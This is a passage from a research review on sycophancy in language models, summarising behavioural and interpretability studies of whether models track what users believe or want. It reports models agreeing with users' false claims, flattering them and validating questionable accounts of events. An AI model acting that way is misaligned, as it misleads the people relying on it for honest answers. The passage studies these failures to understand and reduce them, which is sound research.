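| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Replacing Emma with the user changes only the holder of the belief, and it shifted the answers significantly in all six models. By this test, then, sycophancy does depend partly on the belief being the user's. But the effect is tiny in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and in GPT-4o-mini a third party's opinion had already produced most of the total shift. (The third-party column is harder to interpret, because the prompt also stops presenting the willingness to compromise as known and presents it as Emma's reason.)

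Atwell and colleagues treat the extra weight that models give the user's opinion as sycophancy. However, a user who asks about a negotiation may have taken part in it, and would then know more about it than Emma. Models could therefore favor the user's opinion because they sensibly guess that the user is better informed.

They also tested whether the models' probabilities fitted together, using Bayes' rule. The model gives its initial probability of a deal, the chance that both sides would be willing to compromise if there is going to be a deal, and the chance that they would be if there isn't. The rule is to multiply the initial probability of a deal by the chance of the evidence given a deal, then divide by the total chance of the evidence, with or without a deal. If a model's three answers were 40%, 60% and 20%, its probability after learning the evidence should be

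$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.36} \approx 67\%$$

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of a deal from the evidence alone, 75% when Emma expects a deal, and 85% when the user does. If the correct figure is 67%, its error grows from 3 points to 8 and then to 18. A model with lower estimates might give 50%, 55% and 65%, and the user's opinion would then bring it close to the correct figure. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns, and they describe the second as right for the wrong reason. The first pattern is less informative than it seems, because they counted cases where the model's estimate was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further, so the error had to grow.

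This measure is also less useful here than the comparison between holders of the belief, because its target stays at 67% no matter who expects a deal. Any weight the model gives to anyone's opinion therefore counts as a departure from Bayes' rule, even though Atwell and colleagues say a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence.

One of their attempts to reduce sycophancy shows that a model can largely stop favouring the user's opinion over a third party's and still follow both. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, using the same target whether the prompt gave no opinion, a third party's or the user's. The extra effect of an opinion being the user's rather than the third party's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of adding a third party's opinion to the neutral prompt rose from about zero to 0.66, so the trained model still moved a good deal towards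 the user's opinion, though only slightly more than towards the third party's.

### "I believe" and "the user believes"

A model could favour the user over Emma by responding to the words "I believe", without representing whose belief it is. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied this wording by rewriting 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, each as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. The beliefs and convictions came in two forms, "I believe" and "the user believes". Two judge models scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for things like flattery and excessive agreement. The median score was 1 out of 15.

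The table gives estimates from their statistical model, where a higher number means more sycophancy.

| Form of the message | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief | 0.72 |
| Conviction | 0.82 |
| Belief or conviction, with "the user" | 0.66 |
| Belief or conviction, with "I" | 0.88 |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty. The increase from belief to conviction supports this, but it is small. Sycophancy increases much more from plain statement to belief, and that change in wording doesn't clearly add certainty. People often say "I believe" to soften a claim, so "Couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" may sound more certain without it. The longer version does add an explicit believer. That might make the model treat the claim as somebody's view, as one would expect if attribution mattered.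 It might also just give the model more to agree with, since a reply can compliment a user on their view only if it treats the view as theirs.

The difference between "I" and "the user" is hard to interpret too. Both should refer to the same person, so the models may be responding to the pronoun. But "the user believes" is an odd thing for a user to write, and a model could reasonably take it to be about somebody else. A cleaner test would have the user quote another person: "My brother wrote, 'I believe the answer is B.' Is he right?" A model that agrees with this as readily as when the user says it directly is responding to the phrase, while one that treats the quotation like any other report of the brother's view is keeping track of who holds the belief.

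Dubois and colleagues then had models rewrite each statement as a question before answering. When the same model did the rewriting and the answering, the sycophancy estimate fell from 1.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.51 for an instruction not to be sycophantic. The user's original message was still in the conversation, so the model still had access to the information that the user believed the claim. As with the instruction not to fact-check in Nguyen and Salim's study, what changed was the question the model was answering. (When a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question, the estimate fell further, to −0.55.)

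### When a more credible source is wrong

The claims in *BASIL* and *Ask don't tell* are mostly matters of judgement. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with known answers and varied the source more widely. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on hard multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added to each question a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model judged most plausible. The sentence might be "I believe the answer is B", or it might attribute B to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned B.

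The models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, such as a friend with no stated credentials. That agrees with *BASIL*. But someone who writes "I was talking about this question with a friend, and they thought the answer was B" may be asking because they doubt the friend. A model that gave less weight to B for that reason would be inferring what the user thinks.

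Models also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 50% or 20%. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned B moved most models nearly as much as a real result from the tool. So the same user's influence could vary considerably with the support they offered.

Shapira and colleagues also had the user endorse one wrong option while another source, such as a professor, endorsed a different wrong option. They repeated every pair of options with the endorsements swapped. When models changed their answers, they more often chose the option endorsed by the more credible source, frequently by a large margin. If sycophancy were mainly about pleasing the user, the models should have chosen the user's option more often.

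On one account, factual sycophancy is a failure within in-context updating, the broader process in which a model revises its answer based on information supplied in the conversation. The user's unsupported claim is one such piece of information, and the model defers to it because it gives the claim too much weight, rather than because it is trying to please the user.

### Who will see the answer

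A user can influence a model both by making a claim and by being the one who reads the reply. To separate these effects, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some cases that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in others that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

A null result like this means little if the models ignored the instruction, so Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the answer and what would determine its score. They also gave the models a choice between two options, RELAY and SAFE, alongside the factual question. RELAY earned points only if the user received the reply, while SAFE earned a fixed number of points regardless. With 0.8 points for RELAY and 0.4 for SAFE, a model should choose RELAY when the user will see the reply and SAFE when only the grader will.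 In other versions SAFE was always better, to catch models that chose RELAY whenever the user was present. The researchers say that the models understood who the audience was and used that information where it was relevant, but they don't give pass rates.

This is good evidence against models calculating what will please a particular reader, but weaker evidence against flattery as a habit. If training on human preferences taught a model to defer to claims that begin "I believe", it might still defer when there is nobody to please. The instructions in both conditions also said that the answer would be scored only on its correctness, so a model that sought approval only as a way to score well would have had no reason to flatter the user in either condition.

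The result is also weak evidence about attribution. A model could represent that the user believes B and treat that belief as evidence for B without trying to please the user. The private grader mainly helps test whether the model is trying to please the user, rather than whether it represents what the user believes.

### Is weighing a source a form of attribution?

To give a professor's claim more weight than a user's, a model has to connect each claim to its source. The prompts where the professor and the user disagree show this best, since each one includes both people and both wrong options. A model that registered only the presence of a professor would have no basis for favoring either option. The models in Shapira and colleagues' study must therefore have linked claims to sources in some way, which meets at least a weak version of the holder test.

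The link may be very simple, though. A model could produce these results by giving extra weight to whatever option comes straight after "a professor says". None of these prompts tests whether the model distinguishes what the professor says from what she believes, or whether it can use the link for anything except choosing an answer. One could ask the model which option the user would choose if they took the same test tomorrow without hearing from anyone else. If the model attributes the belief to the user, it should name the user's option even after siding with the professor.

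A second ingredient in weighing a source is an estimate of its reliability, and a little arithmetic shows how much could depend on it. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives a probability of 80% to A and 5% to B. A source that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the nine wrong options, says B. The odds of B against A are then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times (0.1/9)} \approx 5$$

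so the model should switch to B, even if A is in fact correct. With a source that is right half the time, A would remain the better choice. The model should switch only if the source is right at least 64% of the time. When a model switches to B because its user says so, one explanation is that it treats the user as more reliable than that. (Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging updates and don't claim that models follow it.)

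On that explanation, factual sycophancy requires a record of what the user claimed and an inflated estimate of how often users are right. The estimate is a user attribute. The record has a holder and a content, but it doesn't need to represent the claim as guiding what the user will do next. Sycophancy would then depend on something about the user without requiring a full belief attribution. One difficulty for this explanation is that an estimate of reliability should depend on expertise, but a user's stated expertise had little effect in other experiments.

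### Less sycophancy, less updating

If sycophancy is part of a general readiness to update, then models that defer less to users should also update less in response to better sources. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and a reliable source's in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Although Sonnet 5 changed its answers far more readily, the user was about four-fifths as persuasive as the reliable source for both models.

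In half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the user or source suggested the right one, so these percentages aren't rates of endorsing falsehoods. Sonnet's 78% includes many cases in which following the user corrected its answer, and Opus, at only 27%, must have rejected many correct suggestions from the reliable source.

Opus may have been more confident in its answers, and so harder for anyone to sway. To rule that out, the researchers compared each model with itself, with and without measures against sycophancy. The measures that reduced deference to the user also tended to reduce updating on reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The correlation was 0.87 among the four closed models and 0.90 among two open ones.

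### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether deference to users and updating on reliable sources share machinery, Shapira and colleagues removed part of it from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it gave way to the user, either because the user endorsed a wrong option or because the user doubted the right one. For every eligible weight $w$ (one of the numbers that training adjusts), they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss $\ell$, which measures how unlikely the model finds a given response:

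$$\Delta \ell \approx -w \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

If a weight's average score over the sycophantic responses is large and positive, removing that weight should make those responses less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, roughly one weight in ten million. None of the examples involved an expert or a textbook.

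Pruning reduced how often Llama deferred to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% of cases, and how often Qwen did from 51.3% to 29.4%. These tests used the same kinds of wording, but questions that had not been used to choose the weights. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random changed almost nothing. The targeted pruning had little effect on most other abilities, including the ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so it hadn't simply stopped the models from using their context.

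Pruning did weaken the models' response to reliable sources. The table shows how much a suggestion changed the log-odds of the suggested answer, before and after pruning.

| Suggestion | Llama: user | Llama: reliable source | Qwen: user | Qwen: reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model was wrong | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Wrong answer, when the model was right | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

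In Llama, pruning reduced useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. It cut the effect of a user's wrong suggestion by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's correct one by 53%. In Qwen, the cuts were 42% and 25% respectively, so pruning reduced sycophancy more.

The pruned weights might do something simpler than updating, such as helping to copy an option named in the prompt. Llama's results fit this fairly well. Pruning reduced the shift by 35% to 53% when the user or source named an alternative, but by only 11% to 17% when they doubted the model's answer without naming one. In Qwen, however, pruning weakened the effect of doubts about as much as the effect of suggestions, which copying can't explain.

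The researchers then chose a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. In Llama 39% of these were also in the sycophancy set, and in Qwen 30%. A set chosen from plain factual recall shared only about 1%, so the overlap is far from chance. But if the two behaviours relied on the same weights, the overlap should be roughly as high as when the sycophancy selection was repeated with new examples, which was 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. The actual overlap is a little under half of that. Some weights may therefore respond specifically to the user, although the gap could also reflect differences in wording between "I believe" and "a textbook states".

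### When the user only wishes it were true

One test of the pruned models changes the user's attitude toward the answer. The user expresses a desire for it to be B rather than a belief that it is, with statements like "I really want the answer to be B" or "I'd be pleased if you said B". A wish is not evidence about a factual question, so a model that only weighed evidence should hardly respond to it.

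Before pruning, Llama gave way to wishes in 57.7% of cases, about as often as it gave way to beliefs and doubts. Qwen gave way to wishes in 73.6%, much more often than the 51.3% for beliefs and doubts. Shapira and colleagues' account of sycophancy as excessive updating on evidence doesn't easily explain this, at least for these two small models. The models may have chosen the option to please the user, copied it from the prompt, or treated the wish as a request, since "I'd be pleased if you said B" comes close to asking for B.

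Instructing the models to avoid being overly agreeable, and to consider whether the user's claims were correct, reduced giving way to wishes more than giving way to beliefs and doubts. In Llama, the rate fell from 57.7% to 4.3% for wishes, but only from 57.4% to 21.8% for beliefs and doubts. In Qwen, it fell from 73.6% to 41.8% for wishes, but only from 51.3% to 48.3% for beliefs and doubts. The models must therefore encode some difference between the two kinds of message, even if they don't use it by default. That difference could be one of wording, and the comparison is rough because each rate combines several phrasings. The instruction also had a broader effect on Llama, lowering its score on a trivia test from 62.4% to 37.2%.

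A useful control would be a wish that isn't the user's, such as "My brother really wants the answer to be B." Neither the brother's wish nor the user's is evidence for B. If a model favored B only when the user wished for it, copying the answer named in the prompt couldn't be the explanation.

### What models assume their users want

The user's wishes matter more when a question has no factual answer. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks "Was I in the wrong?" may want an honest assessment or comfort. Social sycophancy is the tendency to affirm users excessively in such cases, by validating their feelings, avoiding clear criticism or accepting a questionable account of events. It seems to depend on different mechanisms from factual sycophancy. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, the pruning lowered the average scores for open-ended advice only from 93.7 to 92.7 in Llama and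 from 96.3 to 94.7 in Qwen, and it had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, propose that models flatter people because they assume people want flattery. They showed models a message from "User A" and asked for the three most likely descriptions of that user's state of mind. When the user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, one of GPT-4o's descriptions was that the user "knows they may be in the wrong but seeks validation or reassurance". Across the personal-advice messages, "seeking validation" was the most common word pair in the descriptions. For ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common pairs mostly concerned creative writing.

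When asked for its assumptions, a model may state ones that played no part in its normal replies. To get closer to the assumptions a model uses, Cheng and colleagues had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, trained linear probes to predict those scores from the activations, and steered along the directions the probes identified. Steering had the predicted effect for eight of the nine dimensions. For example, steering towards "the user is seeking validation" increased social sycophancy. The exception was seeking objectivity, which they had expected to reduce sycophancy but which increased it.

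The assumption also seems to be wrong fairly often. In a user study, people expected more objective and informative answers from an AI than from another person asked the same question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned people's preferences from conversations between people and don't adjust for this difference.

Two of the nine dimensions concern what the user knows rather than what they want: whether the user is right, and whether they know more about the situation than the model does. Steering towards either also increased sycophancy, so the results don't show that only assumed wishes matter. They also show how assuming the user is right can keep a model from attributing a mistake to them. Every question in Cancer-Myth presupposes something false. In one, the wife of a man with rectal cancer asked about travelling after his colostomy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave her the full 1.0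 for being right and called her premise "completely reasonable".

### Assuming a wish without indulging it

A model can assume that its user wants validation and still not provide it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about how people use AI. The articles described the same tasks and settings for every copy but gave users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. The researchers then gave the models 300 requests for advice. Before replying, each model scored the user on seeking validation, seeking objectivity, being right and knowing more than the model.

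The copy that had read about exploitative users was more inclined to assume that people wanted validation rather than objectivity, yet judges rated it the least sycophantic on all three ELEPHANT dimensions. That assumption therefore did not lead directly to flattery. The copy's descriptions of users help explain why. 36% of them mentioned themes such as manipulation, deception or gaining an advantage over others, compared with 8% or less for the other models. It once described a user as seeking "emotional leverage" where other models described someone looking for balance or fairness.

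This fits the idea that a model's reply depends on a combination of assumptions about the user, and it means that a validation-seeking score alone is a poor guide to the reply. For example, someone who wants comfort after a quarrel and someone who wants arguments for the next one may both be seeking validation, but they give a model different reasons to provide it. The result may not generalise, because researchers had deliberately trained the model to distrust people, though a similarly trained copy of OLMo-3.1-32B was also the least sycophantic of its group on two of the three dimensions.

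Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing a person with something that has no mind, which is close to the swap that would help in studying factual sycophancy. In a trust game, the model can send up to $10 to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner may return some of it. After ten rounds in which previous players had got little back, the distrustful copy sent an average of $0.08 when a person decided how much to return, and $7.19 when a random device did. The records showed the same amounts, so the model was responding to whether a person or a device had decided. It might have been attributing bad intentions to the person, or it might have learned to link records of low returns to distrust only when the text mentioned people.

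These studies make it plausible that assumptions about what users want influence how much models flatter them. But they don't show that models attribute desires in a fuller sense than they attribute beliefs. A desire, like a belief, has a content. "The user is seeking validation" is a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't specify what the user wants to hear, so it is another user attribute.

Two people who ignored the parking signs might both seek validation but want to hear different things. One hopes to hear that the signs are silly and he did nothing wrong. The other feels guilty and hopes to hear that she is right to apologise to the shop. A model that represented only a score for validation-seeking would have no basis for treating them differently. A model that attributed the specific desire to each person could predict that telling her she did nothing wrong would disappoint her.

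## What happens inside a model that agrees with a user's mistake?

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia, but agrees with a user who says it is Sydney. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, describes two accounts of this. In the first, "blind agreement", the model has learned to please users and doesn't detect that the user is wrong. In the second, the model detects the error as it would in any other false statement, but later processing produces agreement anyway.

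Only the second account allows for a state with the content "the user believes this, and it is false". A model that agreed blindly might still encode what the user thinks, but not that the user is mistaken. Even on the second account, a model might lack such a state, because it could register that a sentence is false without representing that anyone believes it.

### Where the answer changes

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models of similar size multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's option was always wrong. On average the models chose it 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures overstate the rate of factual sycophancy, because they include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, and a model guessing at random would match the user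 a quarter of the time.

In other versions, the users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in the subject. This changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4% in any model. Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't encode the user's expertise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the three levels pointed in nearly the same direction (cosines of 0.90 to 0.997), and the average activation for an opinion with no introduction pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosines of −0.96 to −0.998).

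These cosines probably exaggerate the overlap. Wang and colleagues seem to have computed them after a projection that first subtracts the overall average. The averages of equally large groups then add up to zero, so if three groups have an introduction and the fourth doesn't, the fourth average must point away from the other three. The result shows that the presence of an introduction affects the activations much more than its content does. A probe for telling beginners from experts would better test whether the model encodes the level of expertise at all.

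Llama can respond to expertise in other settings. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, followed medical exam questions with a hint that a person of a certain rank "thinks the answer is B". When a board-certified physician gave a wrong hint, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in the same Llama model, to 29% in Qwen3-8B and to 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. In this study, the expert was someone other than the user, and the rank was specific and relevant to the question. Either difference could explain why the users' own introductions mattered so little.

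Wang and colleagues also changed "I believe" to "they believe" and put the rest of an expert's introduction in the third person. The first-person version produced 13.6% more agreement on average, but as in *BASIL*, changing the pronoun also changed who held the belief.

To find out where in the network the user's answer takes over, Wang and colleagues used a technique known as the logit lens. After its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W$ to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this final step early:

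$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream at the last token after layer $\ell$, Norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

In Llama's first ten layers, no option is ahead. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulls ahead in runs where the user gives no opinion, while the user's answer pulls ahead in runs where they do. The full output probabilities of the two kinds of run diverge sharply only some layers later. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a second stage, in which the model's representations change more deeply.

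A single growing difference in logits could look like two stages, though. The preference measure rescales the logits of the four options so that the highest is always 1 and the lowest is 0. With logits of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, the top option scores 1 even though its probability is only 27%. With logits of 0, 0, 0 and 10, it also scores 1, and its probability is nearly 100%. The preference measure can therefore change a lot before the probabilities do.

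They tested for causation with activation patching, the method used in the lookback experiments. Copying activations from a run without a user opinion into a run with one reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they copied activations at layer 32, Llama's last, where the residual stream largely encodes the answer itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about where the change begins.

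### Does the right answer form first?

Wang and colleagues note that with an opinion in the prompt, Llama "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Their curves suggest that the opinion prevents the right answer from emerging, at least in any form the logit lens can read. The word "overridden" doesn't fit these curves well, because it suggests that the model arrives at the right answer and then abandons it.

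Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that the user's opinion reaches the last token before the lens shows any preference. They worked mainly with the same Llama, using questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong after "I believe the answer is (B)". For comparison, they used a prompt with no opinion and with the letters of two options swapped, so that the right answer moved from, for example, D to B. This swap changes the model's answer through ordinary retrieval alone.

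They then patched in activations from the original run, one layer at a time. Patching undid the change of letters only from layer 17 onwards, so that is where Llama retrieves its answer. Patching began to undo the effect of the opinion at around layer 12.

A few attention heads in those earlier layers cause most of the agreement. When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of four of them with their output from the run where the user gave no opinion, the model agreed with the user on 13.5% of the selected questions, down from 100%. Probes on these "opinion heads" could identify which option the user had named, but were much less accurate at identifying the correct one. In the run with the user's opinion, the later heads, which normally retrieve the right answer, retrieved the user's option instead.

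This fits blind agreement fairly well. If the user's option redirects retrieval, the model can agree without first finding the right answer and discarding it. However, Chen and colleagues looked only at what reaches the last token. The model might have judged the claim at the end of the user's sentence without that judgment reaching the last token.

Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a hint erases the right answer. They trained probes to read the correct option from runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with the physician's wrong hint. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from over 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

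But whenever the model is right without a hint, the correct option is also the one it is about to choose, and the probes may have learned to detect the upcoming choice. They would then pick out the hinted option, which is always wrong, and score below chance even if the model still represented the correct one. A fairer test would train the probes on runs with wrong hints, where the correct option and the model's choice can differ.

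One of Joswin and colleagues' examples suggests that the knowledge can survive elsewhere. A diabetic patient has gone three days without insulin, and the question is what his urine will show. Gemma's written reasoning correctly derives a low pH and low bicarbonate, both with and without the hint. With it, the model then picks the physician's option, which lists high bicarbonate. (The physician isn't the user, so a late shift towards somebody's wrong answer doesn't depend on the belief being the user's.)

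### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey argues for the second account based on a study of twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one of the study's two main contrasts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question, starting with "I believe the answer to", and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and no user asserts it.

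For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its average output at the last token differed between the wrong and right versions, then ranked the heads by this difference. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 for the user contrast were also in the top 15 for the plain statements, compared with about one expected by chance ($15^2/208$). Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67%, ranging from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B.

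Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway".

The silencing result supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Agreement rose from 28% to 81%, so at least 53 in every 100 cases must have switched from resisting the user to agreeing. The heads therefore help Gemma resist. But the result gives no evidence about the 28 in every 100 cases where Gemma already agreed, which are the cases where it supposedly registers the error and agrees anyway.

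Silencing also has different effects in different models. In Qwen3-8B it lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so the same kind of head seems to help produce agreement there. Qwen's accuracy on plain statements stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same result if half the statements were true. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other parts of a large model taking over.

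Pandey's logit-lens analysis doesn't settle the question either. It compares cases where a model resisted the user with cases where it gave way. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two groups peaks at layer 19 and then shrinks. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct judgement. But a difference between the groups can't show that the model ever leaned towards the right answer in the cases where it gave way. If the model had reached the same judgement in both groups and overridden it in only one, the groups should look alike in the middle layers and separate later.

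Qwen3-8B provides better evidence for Pandey's view. It agreed with mistaken users in 100% of the held-out cases. A probe trained on its activations to tell mistaken users from correct ones could also tell false statements from true ones, scoring 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since Qwen agreed with almost every user, its activations must distinguish false claims from true ones even when it agrees with the false ones, whether or not it uses the difference.

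Training against sycophancy also suggests that models can register a user's mistake and still agree with it. Pandey trained Mistral-7B on examples that favoured disagreeing with mistaken users, and its rate of agreement with them fell from 28% to 2%. The corresponding probe score barely changed (0.844 before and 0.836 after). If models were sycophantic because they failed to register errors, one might expect the training to have raised that score.

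Pandey's results may differ from Chen and colleagues' partly because the prompts differ. Pandey's user asks "Am I correct?", which calls for checking the claim. Chen and colleagues had the model complete the sentence "I believe the answer is (", which it can do by copying the user's letter without assessing it. A model might well register errors with the first prompt and miss them with the second, so neither account needs to hold for every sycophantic reply.

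### Why "false" doesn't mean "the user believes it"

Pandey's user contrast sets wrong opinions against right ones. The user states a belief in both, and subtraction removes whatever the two have in common. As a simplification, treat the activations as a sum, where $c$ is everything common to the prompts, $u$ the information that the user believes the claim, $f$ the information that the claim is false, and $x$ anything specific to the combination:

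$$(c + u + f + x) - (c + u) = f + x$$

Plain statements have no believer, so the same subtraction leaves just $f$. Both contrasts vary the truth of a claim, so they unsurprisingly pick out many of the same heads. The user's belief, $u$, has cancelled out. $x$ could include "The user believes this, and it is false", but the contrast can't separate $x$ from $f$. Chen and colleagues similarly object that heads found in this way probably reflect truthfulness and not the opinion.

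Pandey ran several controls on the overlap:

| Control | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test with another set of questions | 13 of 15 heads shared again in Gemma-2-2B | Something peculiar to the first set |
| Shuffle the heads within each layer | Real overlap far above the shuffled overlap in all eight models tested | Both tasks just favour the same layers |
| Silence other heads with equally large output weights | A shift of 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3.91 for the shared heads | Any heads with large weights would do |
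| Use a comparison task with no judgement of correctness | 5 of 15 heads shared | The heads matter equally for every task |

Together, these make it hard to dismiss the overlap as an accident. But none of them removes the difference in truth from the user contrast, and the last one confirms that the overlap depends heavily on that difference.

The two contrasts don't produce identical results. Among the most important heads, the cosine similarity between a head's outputs in the two contrasts averages between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the model. Some of the difference could be about the user, but it could equally come from the wording, since one prompt ends in "Am I correct?" and the other asks for "true or false".

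Pandey also tested agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads ranked highly, but they wrote in a direction almost unrelated to the factual one (cosines between −0.14 and 0.14). Pandey argues that the heads therefore don't carry one general truth signal. The difference in direction would also be expected if the factual contrast mainly measures truth, because opinions about pizza aren't true or false.

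If a model's internal signal that a claim is false appears even when nobody has asserted the claim, that signal alone isn't enough for the model to attribute a belief to the user. The model would also have to link the claim to the user.

Chen and colleagues' opinion heads look like a better candidate for that link, since they respond to the view the user has stated. They don't depend on the exact wording of that view. When the user described the answer as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming hydrogen, eight of the ten most important heads were the same. The heads also seem to carry a pointer to an option in the prompt rather than the answer itself, much as the lookback mechanism uses tags. Moving an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving an answer-retrieving head's output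 did.

However, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the pointer includes the user. In one comparison they replaced "I believe" with the sentence "The answer is (B)", and early heads again carried the suggestion, so these heads may record only which option the text suggests. They made this change to compare Llama with its version from before chat training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, and chat training more than doubled the heads' average effect, which suggests that it strengthened an existing response to suggested answers.

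When the user objected without proposing an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's own earlier answer, apparently to suppress it. Such an objection reveals only what the user doesn't believe, and a model could abandon its answer without representing any alternative that the user does believe.

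### Is sycophancy one thing?

If sycophancy has several mechanisms, a model's view of what its user believes might matter to only some of them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both across all layers.

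That is good evidence that praise and agreement differ. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret because they are defined by whether the claim is true, so the same truth signal, emerging in the middle layers, could separate them. The unsteered model also almost never agreed with a false claim in these datasets, so most of the sycophantic replies must have been written for it. Its activations would then show how it processes a false reply, not what happens when it generates one itself.

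When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along the direction for sycophantic agreement, that behaviour changed by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the other behaviours by only about 1 point. A general push to agree could have produced this seemingly very selective result, because the model already agreed with every true claim and its genuine agreement could not increase. Likewise, when they suppressed genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement was already close to zero and could hardly fall.

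Their test on harder questions about common misconceptions partly avoids this problem, because 49.8% of the model's replies there agreed with misinformation before any steering. Each direction still affected its own target more than the other behaviours, by a factor of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement, so some of the separation is probably real.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In every factual conversation, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. Baez and colleagues compared replies in which the model gave way with replies in which it held firm, so differences between the two groups can't come from whether the user's claim is true. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts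 out neutral, and giving way means endorsing the user's view. The probe scores use the same scale as before, from 0.5 for chance to 1.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
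| Opinion probe, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama represents them differently. In Llama, steering with a separate direction for each kind reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. These were the lowest rates reached before too many replies were neither sycophantic nor firm.

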